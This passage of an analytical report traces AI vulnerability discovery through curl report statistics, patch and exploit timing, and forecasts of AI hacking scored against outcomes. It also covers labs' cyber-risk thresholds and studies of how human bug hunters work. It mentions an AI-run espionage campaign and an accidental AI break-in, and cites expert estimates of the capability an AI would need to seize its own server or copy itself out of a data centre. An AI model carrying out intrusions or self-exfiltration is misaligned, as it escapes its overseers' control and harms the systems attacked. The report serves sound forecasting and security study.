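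Different tools find different flaws. On 24 August 2026 Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security also showed an empty list. Fort (2026) writes in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that AISLE's system then produced 29 reports by the next day, and that six flaws received CVE records. AISLE was advertising its product, but in *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) Stenberg independently credits the company with 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person. He also praises the skilled people who backed up its tools. Evidently, flaws can remain in code after one tool stops finding them.

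Many of the later finds were minor. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the verdicts:

| Verdict by curl's developers | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug with no effect on security | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

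The scanner identified a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but its precision was only 11% because precision counts only vulnerabilities. curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which lowered the precision. Even so, 80% of these reports described ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the reports curl had received earlier in the year. The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. The scanner was much better at detecting faulty code than at determining whether an attacker would gain anything from it. Stenberg says human reporters share this weakness.

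curl is also among the most heavily examined programs in the world, so it may have few serious flaws left. At another heavily used project, the encryption library wolfSSL, 97% of reports proved genuine, by a count that Lbath and colleagues cite.

People still have to assess each report, which Stenberg says takes hours to days, and longer for better reports. His slides quote an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a company's 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking the findings would have cost $128,000, more than 99% of the combined cost of scanning and checking.

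### Time to fix and time to attack

Software makers have many more reports to handle, but the usual measure, the time from report to fix, shows no clear sign that they have fallen behind. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to makers and gives them 120 days to respond, publishes the dates of each report and fix. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was higher, at 148 days, but that quarter had only 28 fixed cases. Chrome's developers took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix vulnerabilities reported by outsiders in 2026, slightly less than before, and fixed those whose reports named an AI system in 16 to 26 days.

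A median for fixed cases leaves out the reports that nobody has fixed. If makers repaired the same number of flaws at the same speed while a large backlog grew, the median wouldn't move. None of the sampled Zero Day Initiative advisories credits an AI system either. Figures from individual programmes suggest that there is a backlog:

| Programme | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep, selected reports | 87 | 82 (94%) |
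| Anthropic, reviewed by an outside firm first | 1,871 | 464 (25%) |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 (5%) |
| syzbot, a fuzzing service for Linux, 2019–2023, fixed within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 (26%) |

The low share for syzbot, which doesn't depend on language models, suggests that bulk reporting was a problem before AI was involved. The programmes differ in their targets and in the quality and age of their reports, so the way of reporting may not be the only cause. Software makers that search their own code avoid much of the difficulty, and three of them have shipped many times more fixes than before. However, Hendrix and Faler cite reports that rushed fixes may have caused a series of outages in November 2026, including at Microsoft and the US aviation authority.

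Attackers don't appear to have become faster either. Among flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. In 2026, public exploit code took slightly longer to appear, with a median of 5 days instead of the earlier 1 or 2. The security firm Mandiant found that the average time from a fix to the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023, but that was before AI systems were finding flaws in real software.

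VulnCheck analyzed the first half of 2026 and found that attackers had exploited only about 1% of AI-discovered flaws (Poireault, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, 2026). Attackers were no more likely to exploit these flaws than others, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*.

Attackers did exploit more flaws. Google counted an average of 18 newly exploited flaws a month from January to August 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. Zero-days rose only from 8 to 11 a month, though they reached 22 in August. Most of the growth came from flaws that were already public, and Google suspects that AI helped attackers turn fixes into exploits. The median delay doesn't measure this increase, because it stays the same if attackers exploit more flaws at the same speed. But the number of disclosed flaws grew even faster, so attackers exploited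 a smaller share of them.

Lbath and colleagues offer two readings. Defenders may have handled more flaws, and more serious ones, without slowing down, or attackers may not yet be using AI widely, or may be using it in ways the catalogues don't record. The second reading could be true even if AI is good at attacking. In demonstrations, Mythos Preview turned public browser fixes into exploits within hours, and GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built attacks on six Firefox releases from public information. Criminals may also have already had more known flaws than they needed, since many companies take months to install a fix.

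Lbath and colleagues' measurements of delays for 2026 cover only flaws published by mid-July, so they miss the months with the most disclosures. That autumn, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language that runs much of the web, within six weeks of one another. Attackers were trying to use it before the agreed publication date. The usual disclosure period depends on such coincidences being rare. Linux's developers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as if it were already public.

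## What forecasters expected of AI hacking, and what happened

Researchers, government analysts and survey respondents had been making forecasts about AI and hacking for years before Big Sleep found its SQLite flaw in October 2024. To be fair, the forecasts have to be scored task by task, because AI systems succeeded at different tasks at different times. They were finding flaws in bulk by mid-2025, but they did not produce exploits for fully defended browsers or carry out complete simulated intrusions until April 2026.

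Some forecasts also covered what attackers would do, which can lag well behind what models can do. Google's researchers have used AI to find zero-days, but that doesn't disprove a forecast that criminals won't do so.

### Forecasts from 2018 to 2021

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how criminals and states might misuse AI, lists automated vulnerability discovery as a plausible scenario. Software would learn from past flaws to find new ones faster and help write the exploits. The report's reasons are close to the breadth explanation. Skilled security workers are scarce, and a trained system can repeat a task on many more targets at little extra cost, so attackers may go after targets that weren't worth the effort before. The report adds that large amounts of data and constant variation might outweigh the "lack of skilled human attention to each target".

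This forecast was right about the direction and much of the reasoning, but it had no probability or date. The same is true of the prediction that AI hacking tools would ultimately outperform people, "though perhaps not for some time", so no result could have contradicted it.

In a more specific story in the report, companies use neural networks to guide their fuzzers, and a year or two later criminals copy the method to infect old phones and household devices, while fully updated browsers mostly resist attack. The researchers warned that such stories were not definitive forecasts. Language models that read code later did much of what the story assigns to smarter fuzzers, and XBOW's agents and researchers broke into Chrome in August 2026.

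The report also cites a survey at Black Hat, a large security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. The researchers knew of no publicly documented case of such an attack by February 2018. The first known espionage campaign run largely by AI came to light in November 2025, so on the public record the majority was years too early, though attackers may have used some form of machine learning sooner without anyone noticing.

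In *Automating Cyber Attacks*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues (2020) examined cyberattacks stage by stage. They thought machine learning was "poised to help" find vulnerabilities, because the work involves large amounts of data and pattern recognition, but they noted that experts disagreed. They also wrote that there would "always be a significant role for humans" in finding and exploiting flaws. They discussed GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, but as a tool for writing deceptive emails.

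For moving through networks, they saw more promise in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They declined to predict when it would matter, but thought it imprudent to rule out a usable system for attackers "within the next few years". They cited how badly experts had forecast AI progress in games. Some had expected a computer to need another decade to beat the best Go players, but it took less than two years. Observers then predicted five years for the video game StarCraft II, and it took eighteen months.

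About five and a half years passed before a model completed AISI's simulated intrusion, so the forecast of "a few years" was, if anything, slightly early. The model was a language model, though developers now train these partly by reinforcement learning. The claim about people is harder to judge. Experts still choose targets, build scaffolds and check reports, but by 2025 the finalists' systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge were finding real flaws for days at a time without human help.

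In a later CSET report on defence, *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser and Garriott (2021) rated machine learning's potential to transform fuzzing and penetration testing as medium-high, their highest rating for any defensive task in the same groups of tasks. One deep-learning fuzzer had triggered three times as many crashes as a modified version of a leading conventional fuzzer. But the systems that learned to attack networks had mostly practised on simulations of around ten machines, and the computation required rose steeply with network size. Overall, Musser and Garriott expected "incremental advances" and no transformation of the industry without further breakthroughs.

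The forecasters said that to count as transformative, machine learning would have to reduce the number of threats that need a human response, or meaningfully change how people practise security. The number of reports needing a response has gone up, for curl's developers among others, but practice has plainly changed. The forecast was therefore too cautious, unless capable language models count as the breakthrough it allowed for, an exception that makes the forecast hard to prove wrong.

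Musser and Garriott also reported that experts disagreed about whether entrants in a new Cyber Grand Challenge would use more machine learning than those in 2016. DARPA later held what amounted to such a contest, and six of the seven finalists in 2025 used language models to write inputs for their fuzzers.

### British assessments and the first SQLite find

In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a forecast for the next two years. The NCSC expected AI to make vulnerability research, exploit writing and movement between machines more efficient. But it expected these areas to "continue to rely on human expertise" in the near term, and any limited gain to go mostly to attackers who were already capable. It judged more advanced uses before 2025 "unlikely", which British intelligence analysts use to mean a chance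 of about 25 to 35%.

Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, called AI's use in attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary", as quoted in DailyAI's *The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns of AI cyber threats*.

The assessment was about attackers, and its statement about 2025 holds up because no AI-made zero-day attack became public in 2024. But AI became able to find vulnerabilities sooner than the assessment suggested. Big Sleep found one nine months later, and the DARPA final took place well within the two-year window. The assessment was about right on exploits, since in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 still almost never turned the Firefox flaws it found into working exploits.

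The NCSC expected AI to help least with moving between machines, with minimal gains for states and organised criminals and none for novices. The Chinese espionage campaign of September 2025 suggests that this forecast was too low. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* describes it as apparently the first publicly known case of AI autonomously carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening* (2026) describes "minimal human involvement". That somewhat understates the human role, since people still approved the important steps. The campaign is better evidence that AI saved skilled attackers labour than that it made them more skilful.

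The NCSC's conclusions proved more accurate than its reasons for them. It thought attackers would need high-quality training data and expertise in both AI and hacking, the same two obstacles CSET had named in 2020. Instead, AI companies trained general-purpose models at their own expense and sold access to them. The NCSC did say that its assessment assumed no major AI breakthrough, and that one could have significant implications for zero-day exploits.

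The first public zero-day found by an AI agent did not immediately change many minds. In late 2024, ITPro used the headline of *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* to tell readers not to "hold your breath" for game-changing AI bug-hunting tools "any time soon". It based this advice on the caution of Google's researchers, who had called their results "highly experimental".

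That was a reasonable conclusion to draw from one flaw, but a poor forecast. Within ten months, XBOW had topped its ranking, the DARPA finalists had found real flaws in software that was new to them, and Big Sleep had found dozens more flaws.

In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged that the most significant development would "highly likely" come from AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit writing, where the NCSC had expected only limited gains 16 months earlier. This was right, though by then it was a less bold prediction. The assessment also expected AI to improve zero-day discovery for skilled groups able to adapt or build their own models. That was too narrow, since a reporter with no coding experience later found a flaw using two free models.

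The NCSC thought fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people would have to stay involved. The forecast period has not ended. Models have since completed AISI's simulated intrusions from start to finish, but nobody was defending those networks. The July 2026 incident described in Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* may be a stronger counterexample, because an accidental break-in has no skilled attacker directing it and Hugging Face is a real company. Whether it counts as an "advanced" attack depends on how hard the company was to break into.

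One NCSC forecast has so far been wrong in the other direction. Attackers were already exploiting flaws within days of disclosure, and the NCSC thought AI would "almost certainly" shorten that delay further by 2027. But the median delay that Lbath and colleagues measured had not shrunk by mid-2026.

The NCSC also wrote that "Technical surprise is likely." Five months later, Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron wrote that AI agents were improving at every phase of an attack "faster than most of us expected". Their essay on Schneier on Security, *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, says that AI agents already rivalled and sometimes surpassed elite hackers in sophistication, which is hard to reconcile with its prediction that the most skilled people would "likely retain an edge for now". The results of early 2026 favour the prediction about skilled people, because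 models were still poor at exploiting browsers and crossing networks.

The essay also counts the 54 flaws from the DARPA final as new, although the organisers had planted them. This made AI hacking in October 2025 look more advanced than it was.

### The survey that underestimated Cybench

The clearest numerical forecasts were about Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from professional capture-the-flag contests. The fastest human team's solving time ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours, depending on the puzzle.

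Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, reported a survey of 421 people that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Respondents estimated the best scores that AI would achieve on five tests by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results:

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 62% | 82% |
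| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research, where an expert's solution scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Among the four tests scored in percentages, the forecasters were furthest off on Cybench. They already expected a lot from AI, since half of them thought it would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

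A few dozen respondents explained their answers, and Epoch AI's analyst found two common mistakes. Some respondents said the test looked hard but didn't extrapolate from past scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because the scores would attract scrutiny. The second mistake concerned what companies would publish, so it doesn't show how capable those respondents expected the models to be.

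Part of the forecasting error came from a mistake in the survey, which gave the best existing score as 35% when the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, which from the correct starting score would have meant a forecast of 72% and half the error. Respondents might have reasoned differently had they seen the correct score, but the outdated one probably made them look more pessimistic than they were.

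The survey's median respondent also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would rate at least one model's hacking risk as Medium or higher by the end of 2025. Within months, OpenAI gave that rating to Deep Research, its tool for long investigations.

Forecasting sites copied both questions, but few people took part. Metaculus' *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* had nine forecasters, whose latest estimate was 82.6%. That is almost exactly right, but it may reflect news from the last weeks of the year. Eight people answered Metaculus' *OpenAI flags medium AI cybersecurity risk by 2025*. A small betting market with the same title as the Cybench question shows a 20% chance for the range that contained the result, 42% for higher scores and 38% for lower ones. Those odds are undated, so they can't be scored as a forecast.

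None of these questions were about when an AI system would find a zero-day in real software, write an exploit for a modern browser or cross a defended network. The reports from 2018, 2020 and 2021 don't give numerical forecasts for those events either. Cybench's hidden-flag puzzles always have a solution and a target chosen by the designer, so an accurate forecast of Cybench scores could still have missed most of what made 2025 surprising.

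### Hacking horizons in AI 2027

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is the most detailed numerical forecast of AI hacking. It was published that April to accompany *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. Dean, who had also helped run the survey, projected the abilities of the best model inside the leading American AI company, even if the public couldn't use it.

He defined two measures. The first, the hacking horizon, is the task length at which an AI can do half of hacking tasks at no greater cost than a top professional team of five. Task length is the time the team would need. Suppose five excellent hackers need five hours to take over the photo site's server. If a model can do half of the hacking tasks that take the team five hours, at no greater cost, its horizon is five hours.

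Top-hacker-equivalents measure how many top professionals an AI could replace. A score of three for one-day tasks means the AI could complete 95% of what three of these professionals can do together in a day, faster or more cheaply.

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Aug 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench score | 40% | 80% | 100% | – |
| Hacking horizon | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 5 hours | 400 hours |
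| Top-hacker-equivalents, one-day tasks | Under 1 | 1 | 3 | 250 |
| Top-hacker-equivalents, one-month tasks | Under 1 | Under 1 | Under 1 | 10 |

Dean began with Cybench scores and fitted the S-shaped curve that test scores often follow. He then converted scores into horizons. A model that solves all of Cybench can do a puzzle that took the fastest team 25 hours. Real targets are harder because no approach is guaranteed to work, and Dean assumed that a team would typically have to try about five. He therefore divided 25 hours by five to get the five-hour horizon for December 2026. Cybench can't measure improvement beyond that point, so from there he tied hacking ability to the scenario's forecast of how much AI would speed up AI research.

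Dean calculated top-hacker-equivalents by multiplying the horizon by the five people in the team and dividing by an eight-hour day. A five-hour horizon therefore becomes 25 hours of work, or about three people for a day. This calculation doesn't account for the difference in required success rates, which are 50% for the horizon and 95% for the equivalents. On the constant-risk model that Ord tested, an AI with a five-hour horizon would reach 95% only on tasks of about 22 minutes. If that model is even roughly right, Dean's figures for top-hacker-equivalents are much too high for the horizons he gives.

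Dean projected a Cybench score of 80% for 2025, close to the actual result of 82%. He had an advantage over the survey's respondents because he published three months after it closed. By then, OpenAI had reported that Deep Research solved 70% of OpenAI's own professional-level puzzles. Dean's projection also allowed ten attempts per puzzle and covered unreleased models, so a comparable result might have been somewhat above 82%.

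The accurate Cybench forecast doesn't confirm the horizon forecast, since Dean calculated one from the other. AISI's measurements of how long a security task models can complete are a separate check. AISI doesn't compare models with five-person teams, as Dean does, so only the growth rates are comparable, not the task lengths. Dean's horizon doubles about every 5.2 months in 2025 and every 4.6 months in 2026. AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, and the next two leading models exceeded even the faster trend. Epoch AI also thought that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol looked like a break in the trend. Dean's forecast of the pace in 2026 was therefore about right or slightly slow.

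It is harder to say whether the horizon had reached five hours by December 2026, because it is an average over "hacking tasks" and depends heavily on which tasks are included. Mythos Preview, announced in April, fully exploited almost exactly half of the browser-engine flaws in ExploitBench. If five top exploit writers would need more than five hours for a typical flaw on that list, the model had passed Dean's mark for that kind of work eight months early, provided it also cost no more. But later in the year, GPT-6 Astra still failed most of Irregular's harder challenges.

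Both measures also cover only how hard a single task an AI can do, not how many tasks it can do at once. A forecaster could therefore get the horizon exactly right and still be surprised by what an AI achieves through breadth. Dean imagined that at the end of 2025 a model could replace one top hacker for a day, but none for a month. By then, a real system had already topped HackerOne's US ranking by testing more sites than any person could.

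In the steepest part of the forecast, which is still to come, the horizon rises from 5 hours to 400 between December 2026 and August 2027, doubling about every five weeks.

### Expert estimates that depend on a score

Some experts have estimated what AI could do at a given level of ability, without predicting when it would reach that level. In a January 2025 poll that Dean cites, about ten people at an online AI security workshop considered a model running in a data centre built to withstand ordinary operations by state hackers. They thought the model would need to handle problems that take a top team about 271 days before it could seize control of its own server, and 303 days before it could copy itself out of the data centre. In Dean's scenario, AI reaches that level around October 2027.

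*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models, each of a different kind of attack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. For one model, nine security experts estimated how these quantities would change as AI solved harder tasks on Cybench and BountyBench, another hacking test. The experts then discussed their disagreements and estimated again. The figures for the other eight models came from language models playing the role of experts.

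The experts agreed much less about numbers of attackers and attempts than about chances of success, and disagreed more as the tasks got harder. That disagreement makes the effects of breadth hard to forecast, because breadth changes the numbers of attackers and attempts most. Across the nine models, no single factor dominated, so AI seemed to help with both quantity and quality. It helped most with getting into a system, running code there and doing damage, and less with moving between machines.

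These estimates have no dates, so they can't be judged right or wrong as the Cybench forecasts were. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

### What the laboratories decided to watch for

AI companies also publish thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. These thresholds show which abilities a company thought it should worry about, though they aren't forecasts. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of that industry group has published a framework that treats advanced hacking as a key risk.

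OpenAI's upper thresholds for hacking ability are High and Critical, the top level. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* says a model reaches High if it can develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The second condition is easier to meet because people may do the rest of the work. IT Brief New Zealand reports that a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

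XBOW's results on HackerOne would have met the zero-day route to High only if some involved exploits against well-defended systems, regardless of how many reports it sent. These definitions concern what a model can do to a well-defended target, even though a thousand flaws in lightly defended websites can cause a lot of harm in total.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, differed from OpenAI's by including a level for models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak security. This threshold concerned scale, since people with modest skills could already carry out such attacks one at a time. Another level, closer to OpenAI's approach, covered models that would let an amateur carry out severe attacks, such as disrupting critical infrastructure. Google DeepMind later set "alert thresholds" on its tests to warn before a model reached a critical level.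 In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas of risk, according to an update to Google DeepMind (2025).

AI systems had been finding software flaws in bulk since mid-2025, apparently before any OpenAI model reached the company's High threshold for cybersecurity risk. On 10 December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High, which implies that none yet had. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's score on a set of capture-the-flag puzzles had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. A High rating would have come at least six months too late to signal that AI had changed vulnerability research.

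OpenAI's expectation proved correct. It had rated models as High by the time of GPT-5.6 Sol. It then said it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and later rated Astra Critical, making it the first model to reach that level, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*. The Critical rating also came after AI had found vulnerabilities at scale, including in Anthropic's search of open-source software.

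Even a model rated Critical may be unable to do everything an elite hacker can. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the challenges in Irregular's elite category. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, so a model can meet it while failing against the hardest.

### The forecasts and their outcomes

The table includes several expectations discussed earlier. "Too slow" means that AI arrived sooner or did better than expected. AISI's expectation is the most striking because the people who misjudged Zero Energy had built it and measured AI hacking as their job.

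| Forecast | Date | Task | Expectation | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hat survey | Before Feb 2018 | Any attack using AI | 62% expected it within 12 months | First known campaign run largely by AI reported Nov 2025 | Probably too early |
| *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* | Feb 2018 | Discovery | AI speeds it up; no date | Happened from 2024 | Right, but undated |
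| Buchanan and colleagues | Nov 2020 | Discovery | AI helps; people always keep a significant role | Systems found real flaws unaided by 2025, using scaffolds that experts built | Right on help, too slow on autonomy |
| Buchanan and colleagues | Nov 2020 | Multi-stage attacks | Usable system possible within a few years | Simulated intrusion completed Apr 2026 | About right |
| Musser and Garriott | June 2021 | Discovery and testing | Incremental gains without a breakthrough | Practice changed by 2026 | Too slow, with an escape clause |
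| NCSC | Jan 2024 | Discovery | Relies on human expertise in the near term | DARPA finalists worked unaided in 2025 | Too slow |
| NCSC | Jan 2024 | Exploit writing | Relies on human expertise in the near term | Models rarely succeeded on Firefox until Apr 2026 | About right |
| NCSC | Jan 2024 | Moving between machines | Minimal gain at most | AI did most of the work in a 2025 campaign | Too slow |
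| ITPro | Late 2024 | Discovery | No game-changing tools soon | Finds in bulk by mid-2025 | Too slow |
| Survey by Binksmith and colleagues | Nov 2024 to Jan 2025 | Hacking puzzles | 62% on Cybench by end of 2025 | 82% | Too slow |
| Dean | Apr 2025 | Hacking puzzles | 80% on Cybench by Dec 2025 | 82% | Right |
| Dean | Apr 2025 | Length of hacking tasks | Doubles every 4.6 months in 2026 | 4.7 months by AISI's February estimate, then faster | About right, or slightly slow |
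| NCSC | May 2025 | Discovery and exploit writing | Most significant AI development in hacking | Both advanced sharply in 2026 | Right |
| NCSC | May 2025 | Multi-stage attacks | Full automation of advanced attacks unlikely to 2027 | Done on undefended test networks | Open |
| NCSC | May 2025 | Speed of attacks on known flaws | Delay shrinks further by 2027 | Median unchanged by mid-2026 | Too early so far |
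| Schneier on Security | Oct 2025 | All hacking | AI already rivals elite hackers | Browser exploits still rare in early 2026 | Too early |
| OpenAI | Dec 2025 | Exploits or help with intrusions | Next models could reach High | Reached by GPT-5.6 Sol at the latest | Right |
| The Ptaceks | Mar 2026 | Discovery and exploit writing | Agents soon do most of this work | Large gains from April | Right |
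| AISI | 2026 | Multi-stage attacks | Zero Energy stays difficult for some time | Two models solved it when AISI first used it | Too slow |

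## Did admiration for elite hackers mislead the forecasters?

The prestige explanation is that forecasters took the rarity and status of top hackers as a measure of how hard it would be for a machine to find vulnerabilities. Someone in 2023 guessing when a machine would find its first zero-day knew that few people could do this, that a good attack on a phone earned a fortune, and that hackers admired whoever managed one. They might have concluded that the work took something close to genius, and that a machine would need it too.

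The inference from rarity to difficulty is weak. A skill can be rare because it takes unusual talent, or because it takes years of tedious study that few people will put up with, and tedium doesn't slow a machine down. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* estimates that researchers spend 20% of their time on computer science and 80% on "giant, time-consuming jigsaw puzzles". Those numbers are a rhetorical guess, but if they are roughly right, anyone who admired the computer science would have underrated a machine that was good at the puzzles.

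If admiration for elite hackers misled the forecasters, their written reasons should mention creativity or genius. Their largest errors should concern finding flaws, which usually takes less brilliance than it seems to, and they should have done better on browser exploits, which even the best hackers found hard. People who knew the routine side of the work should have forecast better than people who knew it from headlines. Forecasters should also have underestimated AI more at hacking than at work that isn't admired.

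### How people find bugs

In 2018, Votipka and colleagues interviewed 25 testers, who check software before its release, and hackers, who examine it afterwards. Both groups described much the same steps: gather information about the program, learn how it works, find where outside data enters, try things there, and recognise a vulnerability. Votipka's thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*, reports that experts and non-experts follow the same process but differ in how varied their security experience is. On the photo site, someone who had seen a dozen missing length checks would stop at the caption code, while a beginner following the same steps might read past it.

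In the interviews, creativity comes up as something beginners use when they lack experience. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* quotes a passage in which people without experience to guide them had to stumble across flaws or rely on curiosity, "personal creativity, and persistence with ample time". A model that has read most published flaws has a good substitute for that experience, so the interviews support the idea that the work is less mysterious than it looks. This evidence is limited, though, because people may find it easier to describe their routine than their best ideas.

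*The Industrial Age of Hacking* also tested two ways of choosing targets. Its researchers, from the US military and the National Security Agency, think hackers have a "cognitive bias" towards picking one program and putting a lot of effort into it without any sign that this will succeed. In November 2019 they split 12 US Cyber Command staff into two teams. Each team spent four days working depth-first on two programs from OpenWrt, an operating system for routers, and four days working breadth-first on about a thousand others, quickly giving up on any that were hard to work with. The researchers then ran each team's fuzzing setups three times.

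| | Bugs found depth-first | Bugs found breadth-first |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 2 to 3 | 23 to 40 |
| Team B | 4 | 40 to 49 |

The researchers admit that a thousand programs contain more bugs than two, but reply that this is why searching widely works. However, most of the volunteers were fairly new to hacking, and two of the researchers led the teams. The trial is good evidence that beginners with fuzzers should search widely, but it shows little about what an elite hacker gains from spending months on one browser.

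A minority of bug hunters report far more vulnerabilities than the rest, which at first looks like evidence of rare talent. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) analyses bounty data in which most participants sold one or two bugs, while the top 1% averaged 27 each on HackerOne and 39 each at Facebook. In *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?*, Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues found a similar pattern across 4,756 CVE records from Mozilla, Linux, PHP and the Apache web server, where about 20% of reporters accounted for 80% of reports.

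But the most productive hunters seem to have got ahead largely by repeating familiar techniques, much as XBOW did later. Dark Reading's *Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures* describes a study in which 191 hunters averaged 43 reports each. Most of them specialised in two very common web flaws, cross-site scripting and SQL injection (slipping commands to a site's database). Another 3,063 people averaged three reports each but found more of the unusual flaws, such as logic errors, though the top group's finds were slightly more severe on average.

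Choice of target mattered too. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 bounty programmes on HackerOne and found that individual hunters soon struggled to find more bugs in any one programme. Rewards rose with each further find, but the chance of making another fell faster. By the paper's formula, a hunter's expected payoff at the tenth find in a single programme is about a third of what it was at the first. Across all programmes together, the expected payoff at the tenth find is about 50% higher than at the first. The researchers explain that each hunter has particular skills and habits, finds the bugs those reveal, and then does better in a new programme. Adding people helped more than keeping the same ones, and doubling the number of hunters was associated with slightly more than double the bugs.

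*Diversity or Concentration?* reports that most bug hunters stick to fewer than five programmes and earn most of their bounties there. Of more than 2,000 reporters in Alexopoulos and colleagues' data, only 83 had reported a flaw in more than one of the four projects studied. A forecaster who pictured an AI hacker as a better human specialist would have missed the possibility of a system that worked on everything at once. That mistake is about how machines would do the job, and a forecaster could make it without admiring hackers.

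Experience matters more in some projects than in others. Mozilla's ten most prolific reporters typically took about three years to reach their best year, but the other three projects showed no such learning period. Nobody knows how much of the remaining difference between hunters comes from the hours they spent searching. Maillart and colleagues had no record of those hours, so a hunter with 40 finds could be unusually gifted or could simply have worked longer.

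*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* estimates how hard a flaw is to find from how likely others are to find it again, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. A flaw may be rarely rediscovered only because nobody reads the code it is in, but forecasters would still have learned more from this measure than from the praise hackers received at conferences.

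### What hackers said about AI and creativity

Hackers themselves often said AI would lack creativity. In Bugcrowd's *Hackers Say Generative AI Unlikely to Replace Human Cybersecurity Skills* (2023), a survey of 1,000 hackers, 72% said generative AI would not be able to replicate hackers' creativity. The prestige explanation depends on this belief, and the survey is the clearest record of it.

Yet a belief in human creativity didn't always lead to a slow forecast. In the same group, 55% said AI could already outperform hackers or would within five years. If everyone answered both questions, at least 27% must have thought AI could outperform hackers without being creative. That view is close to the breadth explanation, and they held it two years before XBOW reached first place.

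A year later, hackers were more doubtful about AI's current performance. According to BetaNews' *Over 80 percent of hackers believe the AI threat landscape is moving*, 22% of 1,300 hackers thought AI outperformed people and 30% thought it could replicate human creativity. The 22% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 55%, which also included hackers who expected AI to outperform people within five years. Bugcrowd, which ran both surveys, sells access to human hackers, and the respondents had their own reasons to believe they were hard to replace.

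Knowing the routine side of the work didn't guarantee a good forecast either. The bounty hunter Joseph Thacker once guessed that AI might find 1% of the flaws on a well-defended site, and later built a system that proved him wrong. Root Evidence's *AI and the Artisan Vulnerability Researcher*, by someone who entered the field around 2000, describes how web attacks that a few specialists once found by hand were later taught, then automated, and became routine. It still concludes: "Machines handle coverage. Humans handle creativity." Even after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, its author doubted that AI would reliably discover entirely new attack techniques before people did. Months later, OpenAI's Linux exploits included ten techniques that its outside experts had never seen. OpenAI hasn't published them, so the author may still be right about techniques as new as SQL injection once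 was.

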